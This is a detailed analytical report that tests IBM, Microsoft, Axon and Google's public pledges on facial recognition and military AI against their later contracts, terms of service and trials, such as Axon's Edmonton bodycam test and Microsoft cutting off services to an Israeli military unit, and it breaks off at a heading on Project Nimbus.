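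Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping "over the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the contract. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Wilding that no use of one-to-many face recognition was compatible with human rights law. He said IBM should honour its earlier statements by ending sales of the technology, especially to police and immigration authorities.

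Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* gave less weight to Mahmoudi's point because border and police agencies in dozens of countries already use one-to-many matching. But it found that IBM had used "general purpose" in a policy paper without specifically defining it. The outlet wrote that defining the term in 2023 would risk looking like an attempt to "move the goalposts", though it thought most people would ignore the definition.

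### Testing the contract against IBM's words

If "general purpose" describes how IBM sells software, the contract does not break the letter's wording, since the Home Office specified the system and ran a competition for it, and no other customer can order it from a catalogue. That reading of the phrase is the more natural one, because Krishna wrote about what IBM "offers", and any developer could use the tool it had withdrawn. If the face algorithm belongs to another company, IBM could also argue that the platform contains no "IBM facial recognition", though Mufti did not make that argument.

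The contract looks less consistent with IBM's pledge if "general purpose" describes what the software can do. One platform would serve visas, passports, border checks and criminal investigations. UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher* reports that the Home Office also wanted it to be able to accept other kinds of biometric data. IBM could argue that all these jobs serve a single purpose, identifying people for the state. That argument is weak because the same could be said of nearly all one-to-many matching. IBM could have settled the matter in July 2020 by answering EDRi's question.

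Krishna's sentence about uses raises a separate difficulty because it also covers other vendors' technology. The issue is whether the platform serves mass surveillance. Mufti's point about video is relevant, because a system that cannot process a camera feed cannot by itself check everyone who walks down a street. But Home Office (2026) guidance issued to staff in August allows still frames from security cameras in requests to search immigration and passport photographs. An officer must have a specific reason for each request, which makes this targeted searching in the ordinary sense. Critics can reply that most people in the database are not suspects. Anyone who applies for a British passport supplies a photograph, and stage 4 would put those photographs on the platform.

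IBM's September 2020 statement does not make the contract a breach, because IBM only ranked the technology as the most likely to serve mass surveillance and asked for export controls aimed mainly at governments with bad records. But the statement weakens the video defence. IBM had asked for controls on the matching software as well as the cameras, so it had not treated the cameras as the only danger. IBM had also told the American government that this type of face recognition carried the greatest risk, so it should have given the public a fuller explanation of why its British system was safe than a short statement from a spokesman.

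The contract is hardest to reconcile with what IBM reportedly told journalists in June 2020. If Rivero summarised the email to Quartz correctly, IBM had said that it no longer sold face recognition tools to any client, and the Home Office is a client. IBM could then defend the contract only by arguing that integrating someone else's matching software is not selling a face recognition tool. Mahmoudi's demand that IBM honour its earlier statements has a much stronger basis in that email than in the letter.

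### The missing post

IBM published the letter on its website in June 2020. By September 2023 the post was gone. According to TechSpot, which found no explanation, copies in the Wayback Machine suggest that IBM removed it in early 2022. The Home Office opened its competition in April 2022, so the removal may have been connected to it, but companies also delete old posts when they reorganise their sites.

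IBM removed the post but published no replacement with different terms, and Mufti still cited the "2020 commitment" in 2023. The removal made it harder for readers to compare his defence with Krishna's exact words.

### The platform by 2026

It is unclear whether IBM has delivered the police stage. In June 2024 the Home Office announced in a notice, *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024), that its "Strategic Facial Matching" project was building a new national face-matching service for law enforcement, with a basic version for searching stored photographs due that spring. The Home Office had used the same project name in stage 3 of IBM's contract, but the notice does not mention IBM.

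The Home Office also wrote in that notice that police wanted to run face searches from their phones. Thirty-five forces already checked fingerprints through a mobile service, and the department thought it could extend the service to photographs that officers take in the street. Such searches don't need video, so if they run on IBM's platform, officers could use it to identify individual people in the street and Mufti's assurance about crowds would still be true.

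The August 2026 guidance still describes immigration face searches as searches of IABS, the system whose algorithms IBM was to replace in stage 3. The work may be late, but it is equally possible that staff have kept the old name for a database whose matching now runs on the new platform. An official from the wider biometrics programme told Identity Week, for *The data search across agencies enabled by the Home Office Biometrics Programme*, that the programme has about 50 customers, including the National Crime Agency and British Transport Police.

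British law on how police may use these systems was also unsettled. The Home Office ran a consultation on a new legal framework from December 2025 to 12 February 2026, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025). IBM's initial term runs until June 2028.

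## Microsoft's ban on face recognition for American police departments

Microsoft announced its ban on 11 June 2020, the day after Amazon announced its moratorium. Brad Smith, the company's president, said Microsoft would not sell face recognition to police departments in the United States until the country had a national law governing it, "grounded in human rights". Microsoft later wrote a ban into its customers' contracts. The contracts cover more conduct than Smith's pledge did, but the latest version clearly leaves out federal agencies. Microsoft also forbids all customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and in September 2025 it disabled services to an Israeli military unit under that rule.

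### What Smith promised

Smith limited the pledge by customer, country and period, but not by purpose. An American police department could not buy the software even to look for a missing child, a use Amazon's terms allow. Police abroad could buy it for any purpose. As with Amazon's terms, it is unclear whether "police departments" includes the FBI and other federal agencies.

The ban lasts until there is a national law grounded in human rights, so a state law would not lift it. Smith did not say who would decide whether a law is grounded in human rights, which in practice leaves the decision to Microsoft. Members of Congress were still introducing bills on face recognition in September 2026.

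Microsoft was also lobbying for face recognition laws when Smith spoke. In a statement quoted by Vanian, Matt Cagle of the ACLU said the company should stop promoting bills in several states that would "legitimize and expand the police use of facial recognition". One of the bills was in California. A state law could not have met Smith's condition, but a similar national law might have, and Microsoft could then have started selling to police under rules it had helped write. Smith's argument supported selling to police under a good law, which was consistent with a pledge meant to be temporary. He said that neither the country nor Black Americans would be well served if all the responsible companies "cede this market" to firms that will not take a stance.

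According to Smith, Microsoft did not sell face recognition to American police at the time, so the ban cost it no existing business. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM refused to tell BuzzFeed News which police departments, if any, had used their services.

### The Drug Enforcement Administration emails

About a week after Smith's announcement, the ACLU released emails between Microsoft and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The ACLU had sued the DEA and the FBI for records on face recognition. In November 2017, DEA staff visited a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to see products including the face recognition service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to BuzzFeed News, a Microsoft employee later summarised that demonstration as "Identify similar faces, develop a face database" and asked how to take "the next step on a prototype".

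In a July 2018 blog post, Smith called for government regulation of face recognition and acknowledged the risk of racial profiling. Four months later, another Microsoft employee wrote to the DEA to ask for a meeting.

ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* reports that the DEA piloted the technology, while BuzzFeed News could not tell from the emails whether anyone had built a prototype. Both may be right, since an agency can pilot existing software without having a prototype built. The DEA had apparently not bought the technology by November 2018, partly because it was worried about the criticism the FBI had received for using face recognition.

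The emails show that Microsoft had sought federal law enforcement agencies as customers for face recognition, so it had reason to know that people would ask whether the pledge covered those agencies. The emails are not evidence of a breach, because they predate the pledge by at least eighteen months and do not record a sale.

In June 2020, BuzzFeed News asked Microsoft whether it had supplied face recognition to federal law enforcement or was doing so then, and received no immediate comment. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said Microsoft had "refused to say whether it would sell the technology to federal agencies". Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly tried to sell facial recognition tech to the DEA* concluded that the company "apparently doesn't have that reservation" about federal agencies. That conclusion goes too far, because emails from 2017 and 2018 cannot establish the company's policy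 in 2020.

### The clause in Azure's product terms

Microsoft's product terms for Azure, which form part of customers' contracts, bar police departments in the United States from using "Azure Facial Recognition Services". A customer also may not use the services if it allows their use "by or for" such a department. Microsoft may immediately suspend a customer that breaks the rule.

This wording is broader than Smith's because it restricts use as well as sales, and because the word "for" means it also covers contractors that run searches for the police.

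Only Smith's statement ties the ban to a national law, which the clause does not mention. If Congress passed such a law, the ban would stay in force until Microsoft edited its terms. Microsoft could also delete the clause at any time without waiting for Congress.

The clause covers only Azure's own face recognition services. A police department that rents ordinary Azure servers and runs another company's face-matching software on them is probably not using those services. Microsoft could therefore earn money from police face recognition without supplying the matching software.

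Microsoft restricted its other customers too. According to Fortune (2022), it decided in June 2022 to withdraw features that infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a face, but kept the technology in its own accessibility tools. These tools include Seeing AI, an app that describes objects to people with visual impairments.

### The Azure OpenAI code of May 2024

Azure OpenAI Service gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, such as GPT-4, through Microsoft's cloud. On 1 May 2024 Microsoft added two clauses about police to the service's code of conduct. As first published, one clause barred use of the service "by or for" American police departments for any purpose, including analysing text and speech. Slashdot's *Microsoft Bans US Police Departments From Using Enterprise AI Tool* quotes a TechCrunch article that described the clause this way.

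Microsoft then corrected the clause so that it barred use only "for facial recognition purposes". TechCrunch rewrote its article to say that Microsoft had "reaffirmed" an existing ban, as quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool*. *Microsoft bans police from using facial recognition AI* (Crowley, 2024) quoted the corrected wording on 3 May, so the total ban lasted two days at most.

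A week earlier, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had launched Draft One, a tool that uses GPT-4 to turn body-camera audio into a draft police report. The first wording would have barred American police from using such a tool if it ran on Azure OpenAI Service, while the corrected wording allows it. Quartz could not establish whether Microsoft had changed its policy because of Draft One. Hale reports in *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* that Microsoft declined to tell The Register why it had made the revision.

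The corrected clause may have placed no new restrictions on American police. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* found that an earlier version of the terms already barred every user from identifying or verifying people by their faces.

The other new clause covers "any law enforcement globally", including the DEA, the FBI and police abroad, but its ban is much narrower. It forbids only real-time face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in "uncontrolled, 'in the wild' environments". The code's example is an officer on patrol whose body or dashboard camera checks passers-by against a database of suspects or former inmates. Microsoft had already turned down a California police department's request for such a system, according to Biometric Update.

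Hale thought the clause left police outside the United States free to use the service with fixed cameras, or to search recorded images at the station. Searches from an officer's phone are harder to classify. The phone is a mobile camera and the street is an uncontrolled setting, but if the officer sends a single photograph and waits for a reply, the search may not count as "real-time", a term Microsoft does not define in the code.

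### The current AI code of conduct

In February 2025 Microsoft merged its codes for generative AI, the Azure face service and synthetic speech into the *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*. The latest listed version, 2.0, dates from 1 April 2025. It bars use for facial recognition purposes "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". The ban explicitly covers both identification (one-to-many matching) and verification (one-to-one matching). The code also retains the clause on mobile cameras.

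In 2020, Microsoft avoided saying whether its ban covered federal agencies. The police clause is limited to "state or local" police, so it does not apply to the DEA, the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft has been clearer about this than Amazon, whose terms still leave it uncertain whether federal agencies are covered. But many people who welcomed Smith's announcement would have expected Microsoft's ban to include them.

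Microsoft may not have intended a change. Hale wrote in May 2024 that Microsoft's earlier restrictions had mainly targeted "US state and local police", so the phrase could come from an older code. The Azure product terms still use the vaguer phrase "a police department in the United States", and customers must comply with both documents.

| Text | Agencies | Countries | Cameras and uses |
|---|---|---|---|
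| Smith's pledge, June 2020 | Police departments | United States | Any camera; sales of face recognition |
| Azure product terms | Police departments and anyone acting for them | United States | Any camera; use of Azure's face recognition |
| Azure OpenAI code, first wording, May 2024 | Police departments and anyone acting for them | United States | Any use of the service, with or without a camera |
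| Azure OpenAI code, corrected wording, May 2024 | Police departments and anyone acting for them | United States | Any camera; face recognition |
| AI code of conduct, police clause, 2025 | State or local police departments and anyone acting for them | United States | Any camera; face recognition |
| Mobile-camera clause, 2024 and 2025 | Any law enforcement | All | Mobile cameras only; real-time recognition in uncontrolled settings |

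A federal agency still has to comply with the rest of the code. One clause forbids all customers from identifying or verifying people by their faces, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for "modified content filtering and/or abuse monitoring". Another forbids "real-time or near real-time identification" of people without their valid consent. The second clause has no exception for police and applies to any type of camera.

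The consent clause closes much of the gap Hale saw in 2024. The current code forbids, in every country, systems that check everyone who walks past a fixed street camera, because they identify people in real time, normally without their consent. The FBI or a foreign police force could still search with a stored photograph if Microsoft had approved the agency as a customer. The code does not require Microsoft to publish its approvals, so outsiders cannot tell from the code whether Microsoft has approved any police agency.

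Some clauses are more lenient to police than to other customers. The ban on using biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion has an exception for law enforcement. So does the ban on inferring sensitive attributes, provided the use is lawful, courts oversee it and the country has "a fair and independent judiciary". Microsoft would have to decide which countries meet that last condition.

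None of the police clauses covers armed forces, so they did not block the Pentagon's access to OpenAI models through Azure.

### The rule against mass surveillance

Microsoft's rule on mass surveillance depends on what the customer does with the technology, so it can apply to an army, a police force or a private company in any country. In September 2025, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." He wrote that the company had applied this principle everywhere and insisted on it for more than two decades.

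Smith also wrote that Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance, but the AI code of conduct does not use that phrase. Its nearest clauses forbid unlawful surveillance and ongoing surveillance without consent, and the code applies only to AI services, not to ordinary file storage. The company's acceptable use policy covers its cloud services more widely. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) summarised the two documents as prohibiting uses that inflict harm or that affect people in ways the law forbids. The rule against mass surveillance may therefore be Microsoft's interpretation of more general language, which would give the company more room to decide what counts than the phrase "a state or local police department" does.

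The rule came under pressure during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

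On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone call recordings obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Protesters occupied Smith's office in Redmond, Washington, later that month, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

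### What Microsoft cut off and what continued

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but the *Guardian*, in a report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, identified it as Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence service. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

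Smith wrote that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, states that the company still provides Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a group of human rights organisations published a letter asking Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

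Microsoft learned of the use from the press. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and wrote that its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files. They found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

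Microsoft presumably held at least some of those records in May, when its first review found no violation. The *Guardian*'s report gave the reviewers a specific allegation to check against them. A cloud company that does not read its customers' files may still be able to find signs of misuse in its billing records and correspondence if it has some idea what to look for.

Press reports have sometimes described the inquiry's findings more firmly than Microsoft did. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* reported that the initial findings showed Unit 8200 had violated the terms of service. Microsoft said only that it had evidence supporting "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting, and it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* lists the contents of the data, which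 nobody examined, among the questions the inquiry left open.

If the *Guardian*'s report was accurate, the military broke Microsoft's terms, and Smith's statement that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance was untrue while the unit was using Azure. Microsoft's responsibility would depend on what its employees knew, which the published summary does not cover. The Decoder noted that the summary also leaves out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and several other organisations asked Microsoft to release the investigation's findings. Reports that Microsoft had fired the general manager of its Israeli business followed shortly afterwards.

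Microsoft can usually enforce the police ban by checking who the customer is, although it also has to know whether a contractor is working for the police. To enforce the rule on mass surveillance, it has to know what the customer is doing, and in this case it relied on reporting by a newspaper with sources inside the military. But the rule on mass surveillance covered a foreign army and ordinary file storage, neither of which the police ban covers.

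In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders voted down a proposal calling on the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National. In June 2026 the company nonetheless announced changes to those checks, including closer review of national security contracts before it signs them. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that it will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Such a clearance may prevent an employee from telling head office what a military customer is doing. Microsoft has also opened a channel, "Trusted Technology Review", through which employees can report suspected misuse anonymously.

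## Axon's decision to keep face matching off police body cameras

Axon, the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, said in June 2019 that it would not commercialise face matching on its cameras "at this time". Amazon, IBM and Microsoft announced their own limits a year later. In December 2025 Axon began testing face-matching cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada, and called the test research. The test did not conflict with the wording of the 2019 statement, but it would have conflicted with the promise that Axon's own ethics board had asked for.

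### What the ethics board asked for

Axon was formerly called Taser, after the electroshock weapon it makes. It often supplies body cameras for almost nothing and makes its money from long contracts to store and handle the footage, according to Techdirt's *Axon Ethics Board Pulls Plug On Facial Recognition Tech* (2019). Face matching could therefore run either on the camera or on the stored video.

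In 2018 Axon set up an outside board to advise it on AI, but not to approve products. By the following June the board had eleven members, from fields including computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each full meeting. Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements covering products in development, and some civil rights advocates declined to join partly for that reason, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

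The board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It said that before any deployment, the technology had at a minimum to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then, the board would have to consider whether such cameras could ever be ethical.

The board recommended that Axon commit "not to proceed with the development of face matching products". The recommendation covered both body cameras and Axon Evidence, the company's online service for storing footage. The board also opposed any city or state adopting the technology without an open, democratic process.

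In one use the board discussed, a camera would look for a small number of people on a local police "most wanted" list. Axon later tested something close to this. The board gave no verdict on the idea, but it warned that a false match could prime officers for a bad encounter with an innocent person.

### The statement of June 2019

Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, responded on 27 June. AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quotes his commitment that the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time".

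Rick Smith promised less than the board had wanted, though he called the decision "consistent with the board's recommendation". The board had asked Axon not to develop face matching, but Smith promised only not to commercialise it, which left the company free to build and test it. His promise also didn't cover Axon Evidence, so Axon could have sold police a tool for searching their stored footage for a suspect's face.

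Axon made its commitment "at this time," without saying how long it would last. Amazon's first moratorium had a fixed term and Microsoft's ban had a condition for ending it, but Axon could decide at any point that its commitment no longer applied. It did not adopt the board's two conditions as its own. But the statement had no geographical limit, so it applied in both Canada and the United States, where Axon already sold body cameras.

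Axon deliberately used the term "face matching" for one-to-many matching only, keeping it separate from face detection and from re-identification, which finds the same face again within one video. The company was working on detection and re-identification so that police could blur faces before releasing footage, and the board supported that work.

Rick Smith said face matching "deserves further research" and that Axon's AI team would keep evaluating the technology and updating the board. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then working on adding face matching to a product.

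Techdirt immediately noticed the caveat, writing that Axon could revisit the decision whenever it liked and might be waiting for the political mood to settle. A commenter on the article pointed to the words "on our body cameras" and to the footage Axon stored elsewhere. Rick Smith had not ruled out face recognition on body cameras when he spoke to NPR in 2018, according to the network's report on the website of BTPM (2019), a public broadcaster in New York State.

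In 2022, eight members of the board he had promised to keep informed, including its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, resigned over Axon's plans for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon now consults a different body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

### The Edmonton trial

Axon and the Edmonton Police Service announced the trial, which involved about 50 officers, on 2 December 2025. Officers began using the cameras the next day. The Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reported that Kurt Martin, the force's acting superintendent, described the watch lists at a press conference.

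The main list had 6,341 people, each of whom police had given a "flag or caution" under headings such as violent or assaultive, armed and dangerous, escape risk, and high-risk offender. A separate list added 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime. About nine in ten of the 7,065 people in total were there because of a police flag. The lists were much broader than the "small subset" the ethics board had imagined, although Ann-Li Cooke, Axon's director of responsible AI, said the aim was to target people with serious offences.

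The cameras were supposed to scan faces only during active recording, not as officers walked past crowds. Officers switched from passive to active recording, which also raised the resolution, when they answered a call or started an investigation. The system then compared the faces of everyone within 13 feet (about four metres) with mugshots the police already held, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Police said they would delete the images of people who did not match.

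The officers wearing the cameras did not learn whether the software had found a match. Colleagues trained in face recognition checked the results later at the station. The trial was to run in daylight only, until the end of December. Martin said the police wanted the test to include cold and winter light.

This arrangement for the trial removed the danger the board had warned about, because no officer could approach a stranger based on a bad match. But Martin said the technology could later help officers detect a dangerous person nearby and call for assistance. That would require an alert on the spot, which the clause on mobile cameras prohibits in Microsoft's own services.

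Errors would matter much more in that version. At one false match per million comparisons, checking a thousand passers-by who are on neither list against all 7,065 faces would produce about seven false matches. Axon said it had tuned the system to make misidentification very unlikely, even if that meant missing some people on the list. This follows the board's advice to worry more about false matches than missed ones when police are looking for suspects.

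### Why Axon tested in Canada

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Rick Smith (2025) wrote that the trial was "not a launch" but "early-stage field research". He said Axon chose Edmonton because its police were a long-standing partner and already used face recognition, and because Axon wanted to start in places where use of the technology was expanding. He added that tests outside the United States would inform "future evaluations, including within the United States".

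Axon also faced obstacles in the United States that Rick Smith did not mention. Several states and dozens of cities have tried to restrict police face recognition, and the Associated Press described real-time identification in public as unpopular across the political spectrum. Smith thought the public broadly supported the technology if it came with safeguards. He cited a Pew survey in which 78 percent of American adults believed face recognition could help find missing people and 74 percent believed it could solve crimes faster. Those beliefs do not necessarily mean that people want it on police body cameras.

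He also argued that "oversight frameworks are clearer" than in 2019, but in Edmonton the police and the privacy regulator disagreed about what the rules required. Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. She told CBC that the police needed approval before starting, according to Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. She also raised concerns about the technology's accuracy. A police spokesperson replied that the regulations required only the "submission" of an assessment and that the force did not have to wait for feedback before a proof of concept, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

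The civilian Edmonton Police Commission had reviewed the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, later said it had not objected because the project was only a proof of concept, meant to collect data for further assessment. Axon also relied on the trial's status as a test to explain why it was not a product launch, and the police did so to explain why they did not need to wait for the regulator.

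"A pilot is a great idea," Friedman, the former board chair, told the Associated Press, but he saw none of the transparency and accountability that should come with one. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he said neither police agencies nor vendors should make such a decision by themselves.

### Whether the trial broke the 2019 statement

The Edmonton trial was within the wording of Axon's pledge. To commercialise a product ordinarily means to put it on sale, and Axon was testing face matching with one police force for a month and had not offered it to others. Critics could answer that a field trial with a long-standing partner is a step towards a sale, and their argument would be stronger if Edmonton had paid for the face matching, but the trial was still not a sale. Even if it did count as commercialising, Axon had only said what it would do "at this time", six years earlier.

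Field-testing face matching on a body camera is plainly part of developing it, so the test would have breached the commitment the board recommended. Had Axon made that commitment, it would have had to withdraw it first and explain why.

Many people took the 2019 statement to mean that Axon was staying out of face recognition, and the trial did end that. Rick Smith encouraged that reading in his 2025 post, which opens by claiming that Axon "paused facial recognition efforts in 2019". A few paragraphs later he wrote that "we never stopped working" and that laboratory research had continued. Axon had paused the sale of a product it did not yet have, so the second account fits the 2019 statement better.

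In the same post he made a new commitment that Axon would deploy the technology only once it could show that the benefits outweighed the risks, with accuracy, human review and transparency built in. This is more informative than "at this time", but Axon would decide whether it had met these conditions, and the post gives no error rate that the system must meet. The post also leaves each police force to draw up its own watch list. The 2019 board had refused to endorse technology that customers could completely customise, because it feared that customers would keep finding new uses for the technology.

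Axon had also not shown that it met the board's earlier conditions. Rick Smith wrote that face recognition had become "significantly more accurate" but gave no figures. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect all face recognition systems and can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The board had called such disparities "a complete non-starter".

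Axon deserves credit for announcing its change of course before the cameras went live, and for giving reasons. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, also has not ruled out using face recognition for proactive identification later. Motorola told the Associated Press that it could add the technology to body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from that use.

### What followed in 2026

Much of the public information about the trial's progress came from police emails and documents that CBC reported on in April 2026. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and the police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January. Biometric Update reported in *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* that it was unclear whether they got the extension.

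The documents also identified the supplier of the matching software as Corsight AI, whose technology has reportedly been used for mass surveillance in Gaza, according to CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026). Essex Police in England had also used Corsight's software and temporarily paused it after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias. Axon does not make its own face recognition model and had declined to name its supplier in December, although Rick Smith's principles for the trial included "transparency and disclosure". Axon's 2019 statement covered face matching products on its cameras regardless of who wrote the algorithm, so using another company's software gave it no extra defence.

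Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes her calling the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Henderson said he expected the police to issue a report on the trial before taking any further action.

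In October 2026 Axon announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Officers with the Pro version will be able to scan a driving licence and search for warrants in seconds. Axon (2026) did not list face matching among the features, so the announcement is not evidence that the company is rolling it out. It said the camera has the capacity to run future AI features on the device itself.

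## Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue

In June 2018, Google published a list of four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. The list included weapons and some surveillance, applied to every customer in every country, and had no end date. While the list was in effect, Google sold cloud services to the Pentagon and the Israeli government under contracts that the wording did not clearly forbid. Google deleted the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

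### The protest over Project Maven

Project Maven used machine learning to label buildings and other objects in military drone footage, which helped Air Force analysts pick out targets. Google joined under a September 2017 contract, and press reports made its involvement public the following March. The company insisted that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News.

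More than 3,100 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to a report excerpted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, Fortune (2018) reported. Google told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019).

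On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that Google had not committed to rejecting other military AI contracts. Pichai published the AI Principles six days later.

### The four exclusions and their qualifiers

In the principles, Google promised not to "design or deploy AI" in four areas. The first was technologies likely to cause "overall harm", but in the next sentence Google allowed itself to proceed despite a material risk of harm where "we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Google would make that judgment itself, so the exclusion ruled out only projects that it expected to do more harm than good, which few companies would propose.

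The second area was weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. The quoted phrase may apply to both weapons and "other technologies", or only to the latter, in which case Google excluded every weapon. Either reading excludes missile guidance. A system that schedules ammunition deliveries is probably allowed, because its principal purpose is transport.

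Software that labels objects in drone footage is a harder case. Its immediate purpose is to sort images, and any strike would still depend on an analyst and a commander, so Google could argue that it does not "directly" facilitate injury. The list might therefore not have barred Maven, the contract that led Google to write it. But the word "implementation" seems to refer to how someone uses a technology, so the ban could cover software built for a harmless purpose once an army made it part of a targeting system.

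Google also excluded surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", without naming a treaty or an institution that sets those norms. Many governments intercept foreigners' communications, so a company could argue that the practice is accepted. The exclusion did, however, protect people of every nationality, which Google's 2026 contract does not. The last exclusion covered technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This exclusion depended on the technology's purpose, so it would not cover an ordinary product that a customer used to commit a war crime.

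All four exclusions applied only to AI, so Google could rent plain computing power to anyone. It is also unclear whether Google "deploys" AI when a customer runs it on Google's servers.

Google gave shorter and broader versions of the pledge on the same day. Pichai wrote that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons". In a separate post, the cloud division said Google "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems". Neither sentence refers to a principal purpose, and "support" could cover a lot of indirect help. But the division added that Google "can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

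Google openly said it would continue some military work. Pichai wrote that "we will continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", and listed cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A news story headlined *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* quoted that sentence, so even people who read only the press coverage could have known about it. The title of Kelleher (2018), *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the pledge's looseness was also noticed.

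Pichai had also written of Google's "willingness to adapt our approach". By April 2024, Google had added the line "this list may evolve" under the exclusions.

### Pentagon contracts while the list stood

The list seems to have contributed to Google's decision, within months, to pass up a large contract. In October 2018 the company chose not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Fortune (2018) reported that Google gave two reasons. It could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles, and it had a commercial objection to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company.

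Google's handling of Maven the following year was less strict. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over the Maven work and use Google's cloud for some of it, buying "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI". The Intercept, which obtained the email, described this as hedging on the promise to leave the project. The arrangement fit the wording of the principles, because Google was supplying servers and not AI, and an internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. But the employees had asked Google to leave "the business of war", and Google would still earn money from Maven.

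By November 2019 Google was telling the Pentagon it was ready for many kinds of work that did not involve weapons, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* (2019). In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it planned to divide among several companies, and Google decided to compete. More than 1,000 employees wanted management to explain at a company meeting how JWCC differed from the contract Google had turned down, according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*.

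JWCC was divided among several suppliers, which removed Google's commercial objection to JEDI but not its doubt about whether the work would comply with its AI Principles. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, wrote that the company would follow the review process it had built around the principles. GovCon Wire reported that he mentioned personnel records, recruitment analysis and medical records as possible uses of JWCC. The principles plainly allowed those uses, but the contract was for general cloud services, which the Pentagon could also use for work closer to combat. Google won a share of the $9 billion contract in December 2022, according to The Next Web.

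### Project Nimbus

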